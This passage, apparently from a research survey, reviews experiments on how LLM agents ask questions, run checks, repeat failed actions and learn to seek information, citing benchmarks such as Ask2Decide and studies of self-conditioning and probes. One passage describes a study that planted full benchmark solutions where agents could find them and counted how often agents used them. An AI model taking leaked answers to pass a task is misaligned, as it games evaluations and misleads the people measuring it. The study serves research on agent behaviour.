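3. The program runs the code on the sampled boards to find the probability $p$ that the answer is yes. It then calculates the question's expected information gain and picks the question with the highest.
4. It finds the square most likely to contain a ship now, and estimates how likely the best square would be after the answer. It asks the question only if the later probability, reduced slightly for the delay, is higher than the current one. Otherwise it shoots.

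If the partner answers wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected information gain is

$$\mathrm{EIG} = H_b\big(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p\big) - H_b(\varepsilon),$$

where $H_b(x)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $x$. When answers are always right, a question that splits the boards evenly gains 1 bit, and one that gets a "yes" on 90% of them gains 0.47 bits. If one answer in ten is wrong, even the evenly split question gains only 0.53 bits.

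The third step uses information gain to choose a question, and the fourth uses a form of the value of information to decide whether to ask it. Like the troubleshooting programs described earlier, the method looks only one step ahead.

It raised the average information gain per question by up to 0.227 bits, reaching 94.2% of the maximum possible with imperfect answers, and almost eliminated questions that could not reveal anything. With the full method, Llama-4-Scout's win rate rose from 8% to 82% against human players and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5, a much stronger model, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost.

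Better questions were only part of the reason, because the program also chose the shots. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *From Questions to Decisions* that more informative questions alone did not improve play in this game. The method also needs a complete list of possibilities, which is easier to supply for a board game than for a failed build.

The partner can also give wrong answers. In that role, GPT-4o answered 72.8% of simple questions correctly, but only 60.4% of those that depended on earlier turns, such as a question in which "it" meant a ship already under discussion. People got about 92% right on both. Across 15 models, accuracy rose by an average of 14.7 percentage points when the model reasoned and wrote code to work out the answer. Running a check does little for an agent that misreads the result, and some models misread even a small board.

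Tang and colleagues tested whether agents ask about facts that affect a decision. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. The agent gets a request and incomplete records. A simulated operator has several facts missing from the records, and the agent can ask it about specific people or objects before submitting a plan. The operator is a language model that the researchers calibrated on 79 sessions with people.

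For each missing fact, a solver calculates how badly the agent might do without it. In simplified notation, the value of a fact is

$$\Delta = \min_x \max\{\ell_0(x),\,\ell_1(x)\},$$

where $x$ is a plan, $\ell_0(x)$ is its loss if the fact is false and $\ell_1(x)$ is its loss if the fact is true. A loss of 0 means the plan is the best possible, and 1 means nobody could carry it out. Unlike the value of information defined earlier, this measure needs no probabilities. It looks at the worse of the two cases and finds the plan that does least badly there. If one plan is best in both cases, $\Delta$ is 0 and the agent has no reason to ask.

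In one task about blending sweets, learning the true price of glucose syrup lowers the expected profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so it doesn't help with the decision. Learning the price of maltose does change the best blend. An agent that asks about everything that affects profit will ask about both prices.

To test whether agents could tell which facts matter, the researchers paired many of the facts that do with "twins". A twin is a similar fact about another object, but it doesn't change the best plan. In a transport task, for example, it matters that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 but not that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40.

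| Model | Questions per task | Facts that matter, learned | Twins learned | First plans that could not work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

When the agents received all the facts at the start, only 5–28% of their plans were unworkable, so most of the failures came from missing information. The agents learned the facts that mattered only slightly more often than their twins, the paired facts that did not matter. On 17 larger tasks, Sol asked more questions, 11.2 on average, but this did not help it pick out the useful facts. It learned 37% of them and 39% of the twins.

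Most of these agents also asked too few questions, even though there was no penalty for asking, the operator could send up to 15 messages, and the agents knew that the first plan would count. Gemini asked roughly four questions per task and GLM fewer than one.

Facts cannot always be valued one at a time, because the value of one can depend on which others the agent knows. The return time of vehicle 1 has a $\Delta$ of 0.353 if the agent knows nothing else, but 0.007 once it knows the other missing facts. A 25-minute limit on rides has a $\Delta$ of 0 alone, but 0.141 alongside the others. An agent that considers each question separately could therefore fail to ask about the ride limit, as in the earlier database example.

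If the operator rejected a plan, the agent could revise it up to twice. With these revisions, GLM's average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62, even though it had asked almost nothing. A rejection, like a failed build, gives the agent evidence, so it can sometimes recover by using failures in place of questions. That is acceptable when a failed plan does little harm, but not when the drivers have already left. The benchmark ran each model only once on each task, and the uncertainty ranges for useful facts and twins overlap, so the small preference for useful facts is uncertain.

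Dong and colleagues' method, described earlier, addresses when to ask. Besides the guessing games, they tested it on flight recommendations and online shopping. In the flight task, the agent sees a traveller's choices in five earlier rounds and must predict which of three new flights the traveller will prefer. It can first ask about features such as price or number of stops. In the shopping task, the researchers removed details from a request, so that "a red Adidas t-shirt, size medium" might become "a t-shirt".

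The researchers compared the method with an agent that never asked questions, one that asked a fixed number, one that stopped asking when it judged its confidence sufficient, and one that stopped at a confidence threshold tuned by trial for each task. The method did not need this tuning, and when the penalty for asking was high, it scored up to 1.36 points higher than the best tuned alternative. To use it, someone has to set a penalty for taking the user's time and a value for each outcome, on the same scale. The method also relies on the model's own probability estimates, which can be badly wrong, as Qwen3-8B's stated confidence was. The tests used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old.

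### When looking removes an option

In the tests described so far, an unneeded check wasted only time or money. Zhang tested whether agents notice when reading something also takes away an option. The 60 tasks use a time-travel story in which the agent can read records about the past, then go back once and usually make one change. Under one version of the rules, reading only provides information, while under the other, the agent can no longer change anything it has read about.

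In one task, a dance troupe will perform only if someone loads a dragon head onto its van and the troupe goes to the right gate. There is a 30% chance that someone has already loaded the head. A public notice names the gate, and a photo shows whether the head was left behind. The agent should read the notice, then go back and load the head itself, which guarantees success. If the agent looks at the photo first, it has a 70% chance of seeing the head still in the hall, and it can then no longer load the head. Looking at the photo first therefore lowers the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

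Zhang calls a record like the photo a "trap." For the 30 tasks built around a trap, the table shows the share of runs in which each model read it.

| Model | Reading is harmless | Reading fixes the facts | Reading fixes the facts, and a note says which |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 0% |
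| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 72% | 81% |

DeepSeek Flash almost always avoided the trap and succeeded in 89% of runs, close to the best policy's 91%. Sonnet 5.5 read the trap more often when it was harmful than when it was harmless, and succeeded in only 67% of runs. In 15 other tasks where one record was essential, DeepSeek, Haiku, Luna and Sonnet read it in at least 89% of runs, so the models were not just reading everything or nothing.

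Haiku, Luna and Sonnet seem to have understood the rule but not applied it in time. After reading a trap that blocked the change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never tried to make that change. Sonnet tried in about two fifths of such cases, but usually wrote that the attempt would fail. In one task, Haiku correctly wrote before reading anything that it could succeed about 60% of the time by acting at once. It also wrote that a bad result from the record would make success impossible. It then read the record without comparing the two plans, and this cut its chance of success to 30%.

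Adding a reminder to every record that reading it could make some changes impossible, without naming any, removed most of these errors. The rate of trap reads fell to 3% for Haiku, 6% for Luna and 1% for Sonnet, about as low as with notes that named the exact fact. A similar sentence placed once, in the rules, removed only a third to a half of the trap reads. GPT-4o-mini did not benefit from any of these reminders.

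Zhang suggests that developers might put such warnings in each tool's description instead of once in an agent's general instructions, but did not test this. Zhang also cites another benchmark in which describing a function's effects in its documentation made no measurable difference. The reminder might also make agents too cautious on tasks where a record determines a fact but is still worth reading, because Zhang did not test it on such tasks.

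The tasks are short stories with stated probabilities and an explicit rule about looking. Agents in real use seldom get such a rule, and reading most logs doesn't change them. Looking can still have consequences in practice, as when opening a message alerts its sender or a laboratory test uses up the only sample. The exact rates also depend on the wording. When Zhang rephrased the rule without changing its meaning, Sonnet's rate of trap reads rose by another 21 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 both drafted and checked the tasks, and no independent person has validated them. The results are good evidence that several models can overlook the consequences of a check, but they don't show how often this happens in practice.

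### Too much, too little, or regardless of cost

Different models can make opposite mistakes on the same task. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated a laboratory that can take 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidate proteins. Each measurement is slightly inaccurate, so a high reading may be partly luck. The agent can measure a new candidate or measure a promising one again. At the end, the agent names one candidate and is scored on that candidate's true value.

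Five models were tested on an artificial set of proteins and two real sets, with the names scrambled so that the models could not rely on memory. The table covers the artificial set and one real set, GB1. For comparison, it includes a simple fixed rule that tries small variations on the best candidate so far and repeats a preset number of measurements each round.

| Agent | Repeated measurements, artificial set | Score | Repeated measurements, GB1 | Score |
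|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 7.70 | 91.9% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.0% | 7.76 | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.9% | 7.62 | 63.3% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.1% | 7.67 | 19.4% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 7.69 | 11.1% | 4.90 |
| Fixed rule | 23.8% | 7.87 | 0.9% | 6.09 |

The best possible score is 8.762. On the artificial set, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Opus 4.7 repeated measurements far more than the fixed rule did, while Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated them too little. It often chose a candidate it had measured only once, and it lost more than the fixed rule did by picking the wrong candidate from those it had tried. On GB1, the fixed rule did best with almost no repetition, so even Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated measurements more than the rule did. The right amount of checking therefore depends on the task.

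When Karim and Keon made every reading exact, so that repeating a measurement had no value as a check, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Opus 4.7 still used between half and nearly all of their measurements on candidates they had already tried, which is close to a retry loop. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced the repetition in all three, while giving them a summary of their own readings changed it by at most five percentage points. They seem to have repeated measurements largely because they had trouble coming up with new candidates.

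The comparison slightly favours the fixed rule, because Karim and Keon chose its number of repeats after the runs, to give the best average score on each set. The models had no tools, such as a program to analyse the readings, so agents with tools might do better.

Most models buy too many checks when a prompt lists a check and its price, so the tests as a whole do not support a general claim that language models check too little. Some models hardly respond to the price. Qwen3-8B, for example, always tested first. GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest exception, with no errors in 74 decisions about whether to test. But its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, still found only about half of the facts that mattered in Ask2Decide, where the agent had to think of the questions itself. Sonnet 5 likewise bought every worthwhile audit in the seven matched scenarios but missed the informative action when nothing labelled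 it as a check.

That difference may explain why the recorded runs seem to show the opposite. In those runs, many agents failed because they acted on unverified assumptions. Nobody had given them a list of options that included verifying the assumption and said it would take one minute. An agent can be too willing to run a check it is offered and still miss the check it needs because it never thinks of it. If so, a general instruction to check more would probably add needless tests without reliably producing the useful ones. The file-reading and planning tests suggest that an agent gains more from knowing what could be wrong, how likely each possibility is, and which possibilities would change its next action.

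## Experiments on why agents repeat themselves

Experiments support four of the proposed causes of repetition. An agent may copy earlier actions from its own context, or it may carry on because nothing it sees has changed. It may wrongly predict that the next attempt will work. Or the model may contain the information that another action is better and still not choose it. The table applies each explanation to an agent that keeps rerunning a failing build.

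| Proposed cause | Why the agent reruns the build | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Its context already contains several reruns | Deleting the earlier reruns makes no difference |
| No visible change | Every rerun returns the same line, "build failed" | Varying what the agent sees after a failure makes no difference |
| Wrong beliefs | It overestimates the chance that the next run will pass | It keeps rerunning the build after its estimate has dropped |
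| Information not used | Something inside the model favours reading the log, but the model picks the rerun | Strengthening that internal signal does not change the choice |

To show that something causes repetition, researchers have to change it and see whether the agent behaves differently. They have done this most convincingly for copying. None of the experiments used the strongest models of late 2026.

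### Copying from the context

Language models learn to predict how a text continues. If a prompt contains several worked examples, a model usually follows their pattern, which helps when the examples are good. An agent's context also contains its own earlier actions, and the model may treat these as examples too.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game in which a player presses one of ten buttons and gets a random reward. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models an invented history of presses in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even if its rewards were low. The 27-billion-parameter model chose it only 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected by chance, and its choice became less certain as the number of repeats grew. Larger models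 may no longer do the simplest kind of copying.

But mistakes in the context can lead to more mistakes, even in very large models. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of 100 common words, each with a number. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total still got credit.

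The largest models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was fully correct, so the length of the context was not the problem. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained these models to succeed at a task and not just to continue a text. Another is that the harness deleted their reasoning after each turn, which left less to imitate.

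The size of the effect probably depends on how hard each step is. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models kept an accurate count over many turns when they only had to add 1 each time.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a retry than a wrong sum is. The researchers inserted the same wrong answer into a conversation several times, as if the model had given it, and then asked the same question again. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all did worse. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% on questions about shapes, and by 36% on programming problems after five wrong solutions.

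They also gave seven small open models difficult science questions with four possible answers. The table shows what share of the wrong answers from three of these models matched the inserted answer.

| Model | After 2 insertions | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 45% | 94% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 72% | 77% |
| Qwen3 4B | 87% | 90% | 94% |

A model that picked one of the three wrong answers at random would match the inserted one a third of the time. Nam and colleagues chose the inserted answer at random, so the models were not just repeating their own usual mistake.

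Correct answers in a model's history can also make it repeat itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 27 different programs in 50 attempts at one problem. When its history contained the same correct program five times, it wrote only one distinct program in 50 attempts. Variety fell on four of the five problems tested and rose on the other.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned before it answered, so reasoning does not always protect a model from earlier wrong answers, although Sinha and colleagues found that it protected Qwen3. The results may differ because the running-total task had a new sum at every turn, whereas Nam and colleagues asked a question that the model appeared to have answered already. Nobody told the models that the earlier answers were wrong. An agent with a failed build has an error message, and these experiments do not show how much models would still copy earlier answers after seeing one.

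Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in real agents by reading other researchers' notes on failed runs. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, looked like self-conditioning, as did 33% in a simulated web shop and 48% in a simulated household. They did not test whether self-conditioning caused these failures.

### Actions that become more predictable

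If copying builds up, an agent should become more predictable before it enters a loop. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues measured predictability by the entropy of the agent's next command, calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to each word. Lower entropy means a more predictable command. In runs that ended in a loop, entropy drifted below its level in other runs tens to hundreds of turns before the loop began.

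Copying is only one possible cause of this pattern, because an agent that has run out of ideas would also become predictable. Nam and colleagues' experiment gives better evidence that repetition in the context can lower entropy, because they controlled the repetition. After ten insertions, the entropy of Llama 3.1 8B's answers fell from 1.16 bits to 0.48, and that of Qwen3 4B's fell from 0.78 to 0.02.

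The research note also describes two attempts to reverse the fall. One made the model's choice of words more random, and the other replaced its history with a summary. For an 8-billion-parameter agent, Klear-8B-SFT, the share of runs with loops fell from 26.7% to 22.9% with more randomness and to 24.5% with summaries. For Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, it fell from 13.7% to 8.2% and 9.6%, respectively. Most loops remained after either change, so low randomness can explain only part of the problem.

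*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) got larger effects by deleting parts of the history. It tested three small models, none of which reasoned at length before acting, in eight environments such as mazes and web shops. Qwen3-8B scored 54.4 on average with its full history and 64.9 with only the last six turns. It scored 68.9 when the harness let the history grow to 12 turns and then cut it back to the latest one. Adding summaries of the deleted turns gave almost the same score, 68.8, so the benefit seems to come mainly from deleting turns.

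The researchers think the deleted turns had encouraged imitation. When Qwen3-8B wrote a reply, it gave unusual weight to words at about the same position in its earlier replies, as if following a template. That is a correlation, and deleting a turn removes the observation as well as the action, so neither result proves that imitation was the cause. Deleting turns can also remove information the agent needs. In the household simulation, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 with its full history but only 54.5 when the harness cut the history back.

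*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that models in conversations followed their earlier responses about as closely when the history was poor as when it was good. This matters for agents because sticking to earlier reasoning would do little harm if they did it only when that reasoning was sound.

### Failures that change nothing the agent can see

In the household run described earlier, the agent got the reply "Nothing happens" more than 30 times and the scene never changed. Zenkri and Brock (2026) suggest in *Probing an Embodied LLM* that such feedback keeps an agent in a loop because it contains nothing new to prompt a different action. As the earlier example with four squares showed, a second identical failure is still evidence. An ideal agent would use it, but a language model may not change its choice until its observations look different.

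Zenkri and Brock studied why agents repeat themselves using a Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts. Each part has two positions, and some parts block others. The agent has 20 moves to free a target part and must discover by trial and error which parts block which. OpenAI's o1 chose the moves, and a robot arm carried them out. The model received ordinary photographs of the puzzle, photographs with depth information, or an exact text description.

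It solved eight of ten trials in each of the three conditions. With ordinary photographs, it misjudged the result of a move 22% of the time and took up to 11 moves to reach that success rate. With the exact text description, it misjudged only 5% of the time but took up to 15 moves. Ten trials per condition are too few to conclude much from the difference in moves.

The researchers then ran a text-only simulation with GPT-4o. After each move, they reversed the reported outcome with a set probability between 0% and 60%, without changing the puzzle. GPT-4o solved 23.3% of trials when every report was true. Its success rate was highest when 40% of the reports were false, at roughly 66%, or about 2.85 times the rate with true reports.

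If a move is equally likely to work or fail, an accurate report provides 1 bit of information, while a report that is false 40% of the time provides about 0.03 bits. GPT-4o therefore did far better with feedback that contained almost no information. The theorem that free information cannot hurt assumes that an agent interprets and uses the information correctly, and GPT-4o evidently did not.

Zenkri and Brock counted a loop whenever the same sequence of three or more moves occurred at least twice in a trial. Loops occurred in about 80% of trials with true reports, and their rate was about 26% lower when 40% of the reports were false. Across the simulation, loop probability correlated negatively with success (−0.69).

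Because the researchers set the error rate themselves, the simulation is good evidence that false reports raised GPT-4o's success rate, but weaker evidence that they did so by breaking loops. A trial that succeeds early has fewer moves in which a sequence could repeat, so successful trials would contain fewer loops even if loops did no harm. False reports may also have made the agent's moves more random, which might be enough to solve a puzzle with only four parts.

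The simulation changed both how accurate the feedback was and how much it varied. To test variety alone, researchers could keep each error message accurate but vary its wording. Zenkri and Brock consider their explanation plausible but unproven, and note that both models are out of date.

### Overconfidence that survives failure

An agent that expects a retry to work has a good reason to retry, even if its expectation is wrong. In the build example, rerunning first is the best plan for an agent that puts the chance of a transient fault above 96%. If that estimate is too high, the mistake is in the agent's beliefs, not in how it chooses.

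*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether failure corrects such beliefs. The researchers offered each model a series of nine programming contracts, which it could accept or decline. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one lost $1. The tasks were chosen so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. On average, accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing, while perfect judgement would earn 50 cents per contract. Before each decision, the model could see the results of its earlier contracts and had to estimate its chance of success.

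The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, allowing for some aversion to risk. But the models overestimated these chances. Even at the ninth contract, every model predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

Some models still learned to make better choices. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious, but no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero.

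Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every step of fixing a real software bug. All the Claude Sonnet models, up to Sonnet 4.5, became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose even on bugs they failed to fix, though more slowly than on bugs they fixed. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length, including GPT-5.1, were no better at predicting their success than the others.

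An agent that grows more confident while it fails would have little reason to stop and investigate. But the researchers asked about success on a whole task, not about the chance that a particular failed action would work next time. Each contract was for a new task, so accepting another one was not a retry. The researchers also observed the models' confidence without changing it, so the link between confidence and choice is a correlation.

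Some experimental evidence suggests that beliefs affect whether an agent checks first. In the file-reading task described earlier, Ding and colleagues put probabilities into a small model's prompt, and the model then adjusted its testing to how much the tests cost. But beliefs cannot easily explain every case. In the search experiment by Zhang, Wan and colleagues, most models kept using a tool after rating its results useless. They may have expected the next search to go better, or their expectations may have had little effect on their choice.

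### Useful findings left unused

An agent's beliefs can also stay wrong because it ignores what it finds. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing the full solution to a task where an agent was likely to come across it. In two benchmarks, the solution was in a file in the agent's working folder, usually called `solution.sh`. In the third, it was available through a command described as returning the complete solution. The table gives the range across three models: gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A.

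| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it tried to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The agents seem more likely to have overlooked the solution than to have decided against using it. Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify what gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 itself wrote after seeing the solution but not using it. By its classification, the agent's reasoning never mentioned the solution in at least half of the cases on every benchmark. Agents stated a preference for their own approach in at most 5% of cases and never expressed suspicion of a trap. However, an agent's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it.

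The researchers then changed the conditions for gpt-oss-120b. On Terminal-Bench, they sent a message when the agent first saw the file, asking whether anything it had observed could be relevant. With the message, the agent used the solution in 53% of runs, up from 37%, and completed 60% of tasks, up from 56%. At the lowest reasoning setting, it used the solution in 18% of the runs in which it saw the file, compared with 46% at the highest. Making its choice of words more random had no noticeable effect.

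Giving the agent an extra tool for editing files made it less likely to use the solution. On SWE-Bench Verified, the rate fell from 17% to 11% in one harness and from 16% to 8% in another, although the tool helped the agent fix more bugs on the unmodified benchmark. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with a dedicated editor start editing out of habit instead of looking around first.

These comparisons show that prompts, reasoning and tools affect whether an agent uses what it finds. They don't show how often failing to do so causes retry loops. An agent wouldn't expect to find a ready-made solution in a folder, but when it opens a log, it is looking for an error. The study by Jiang and colleagues is closer to the second situation. In two thirds of the failed household runs they examined, the agent had overlooked information already in its context.

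In other settings, agents never obtain the information. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) concluded that agents' limited understanding of their surroundings came more from exploring too little than from difficulty recalling what they had seen.

### Better actions identified but not chosen

A model can work out the right action and then take a different one. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to play the button game using a standard rule, which scores each button by its average reward plus a bonus that is larger for buttons pressed less often. The model had to write out the rule, calculate the scores and then choose a button.

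The agent calculated correctly which button was best in 87% of decisions. Yet it mostly chose the best of the buttons it had already tried (58%) and seldom chose the one it had calculated was best (21%). When the researchers had it try every button once at the start, it performed almost as well as the rule, so it could use information about the buttons but did not collect enough by itself.

The button game differs from a retry loop because the model stuck with an action that had earned some reward, while an agent in a retry loop repeats one that has failed. The model is also small and old, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

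Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, looked for a similar gap inside models, including ones that went round in circles. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that tries to read the value of each possible action from these numbers:

$$\hat{V} = Wh + b.$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $\hat{V}$ lists the estimated values of the actions, and training sets $W$ and $b$.

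In one environment, the agent crossed a five-by-five grid and could see only neighbouring squares. An action's true value depended on how short a path it left to the goal, given the obstacles seen so far. In the other environment, the agent shopped on a simulated website. The researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the agent continue 40 times from that point and averaging its final rewards.

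| Environment and model | Probe right, agent wrong | Agent right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5 7B | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5 32B | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5 7B | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5 32B | 39.8% | 9.5% |

When the agent chose badly, the probe usually identified the better action, and in the grid it did so more than 95% of the time. Simply moving towards the goal could have produced many of these right answers, but the probe also did well where an obstacle required a detour.

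A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model itself forms a judgement about what to do. The researchers trained the probe on the right answers, so it may have learned to reach that judgement by combining facts, such as the positions of obstacles, in a way the model never did.

They therefore changed the hidden states to see whether the agent's choices changed. Pushing a hidden state in the direction that the probe used to read value had little consistent effect. They then compared pairs of situations in which the values of actions differed, such as the same grid with one square open or blocked, and measured how the hidden states differed. From these pairs they learned a matrix $B$ such that

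$$\Delta h \approx B\,\Delta v,$$

where $\Delta v$ is the difference in value and $\Delta h$ is the difference in hidden state. Adding $B\,\delta v$ to a hidden state, where $\delta v$ is the desired change in value, shifted the model's preference towards the action that the probe favoured, especially in later layers. Random changes of the same size did not do this consistently.

Finally, the researchers used the probe to pick the better action during a run, and used the learned change to push the agent towards it. In the grid, the agent was in a loop if it alternated between two actions twice in a row.

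| Environment and model | Success or reward | Runs with loops |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5 7B | 14% → 30% | 85% → 64% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 58% → 64% | 43% → 38% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5 32B | 59% → 68% | 41% → 32% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.473 → 0.501 | 7.2% → 6.1% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.417 → 0.458 | 15.5% → 14.9% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.358 → 0.452 | 2.0% → 1.8% |

The grid results come from 100 maps, so a gain of six percentage points could be luck. The system also replaced any move into a known obstacle or off the grid with the probe's preferred move, which may explain part of the improvement. In the shop, loops became only slightly less common.

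The experiment is good evidence that these hidden states influence what the agent does, but weaker evidence that agents loop because they fail to use values they have already worked out. The probe adds information it learned from the researchers' answers, and good advice may reduce looping regardless of the original cause. The method also requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers cannot apply it to closed models such as Claude or GPT-6.

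### Telling the causes apart

Many of these experiments affect several possible causes at once. Cutting back an agent's history removes its repeated actions, the identical error messages and any mistaken diagnosis it has written down. A message asking an agent to reflect might correct a wrong belief or help the agent act on a correct one.

A sharper test would save an agent's state just after a second failed build and continue from several copies, each with one change:

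- Replace the earlier reruns with a short note that they failed, to test copying.
- Reword the second error message without adding any facts, to test whether the agent needs to see something new.
- State the probability that the fault is transient, to test the agent's beliefs.
- Ask the agent to compare a rerun with reading the log before it chooses, to test whether it uses what it already has.

Researchers would need to repeat this on many failures, including some that are transient, because a change that stops every rerun would also stop the sensible ones.

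The results might well differ in current models, which usually reason before they act. Reasoning removed self-conditioning in Qwen3 and made gpt-oss-120b more likely to use what it found. But Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated mistakes even with reasoning, and reasoning did not help models predict their own success. The newest models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6 for copying, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for overconfidence, and GLM-4.7 for unused findings. The evidence on unchanging feedback and on unused internal values comes only from older or smaller models.

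## Can training teach agents to seek information?

Developers can train a model to behave differently after a failure, but what it learns depends on what the training rewards. An outcome-only reward, which scores only a run's final result, can raise an agent's success rate without making it better at finding information.

Training often gives agents nothing to learn from. In a common training method called GRPO, a model attempts each task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that task. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this happened early in training, with five attempts per task. For Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, all five scores matched in 76% of groups on τ²-bench, a set of long customer-service tasks, and in 31% and 38% of groups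 on two other benchmarks.

### Information self-locking

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, describe a problem they call information self-locking, which can keep an agent from improving even when its scores vary. An agent needs to choose actions that bring in evidence and update its beliefs when the evidence arrives. An informative action improves the final result only if the agent uses what it learned, and the agent gets practice at using evidence only if its actions bring some in. If it is weak at both, training on outcomes alone does little to improve either.

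Suppose an agent repairs a failed build 90% of the time if it reads the log correctly and 30% of the time otherwise. If it misreads nine logs out of ten, opening the log raises its success rate by only 6 percentage points, from 30% to 36%. That difference is hard to detect in a few dozen attempts, so training barely reinforces opening the log. If the agent opens the log in only one run out of 20, it also has few chances to learn to read logs. An agent that read nine logs out of ten correctly would gain 54 points from opening the log, and training would soon reinforce doing so.

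Zou and colleagues express this mathematically. Let $I$ be how much an ideal reasoner's confidence in the true answer would rise, given the evidence from the agent's actions. Let $C$ be the sum of the rises in the agent's own confidence in that answer. In simplified form, a training update of size $\eta$ can improve them by at most

$$\Delta I \le \eta\,\alpha\,C, \qquad \Delta C \le \eta\,(\beta_I I + \beta_C C),$$

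where $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ are constants that depend on the task. When $I$ and $C$ are both close to zero, neither can grow quickly. The result rests on several assumptions about how beliefs affect rewards, and it limits the speed of escape without ruling escape out.

The researchers looked for the trap in two tasks. In the first, an agent works out a user's tastes by asking which of two items the user prefers on certain attributes. A question is useless if one item is better on every attribute, because any user would pick that item. In the second task, called MediQ, an agent questions a simulated patient and then answers a medical question about the case. On both tasks, reward rose during training, but the agent's questions became no more informative and sometimes became less so.

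To find out why, Zou and colleagues kept the agent's questions fixed and had a stronger reasoner interpret the answers. The link between informative questions and reward became much stronger, because the agent's poor use of the answers no longer hid the value of its better questions.

They then replaced every answer from the MediQ patient with "Unknown" and measured the agent's accuracy.

| | Real answers | Every answer "Unknown" |
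|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25% | 30.50% |
| After outcome-only training | 61.00% | 55.50% |

Without the patient's answers, accuracy fell by 10.75 points before training and by 5.5 points after it. Training raised accuracy by 25 points when the patient revealed nothing and by about 20 points when the patient answered, so most of the improvement probably did not come from the conversation. The agent seems to have learned to answer from the case description it received at the start. It also changed its mind less, as shown by a measure of belief consistency that rose from 78.7 to 92.8. Some of this change may be justified, since a better first guess needs less revision.

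### Moving credit between steps

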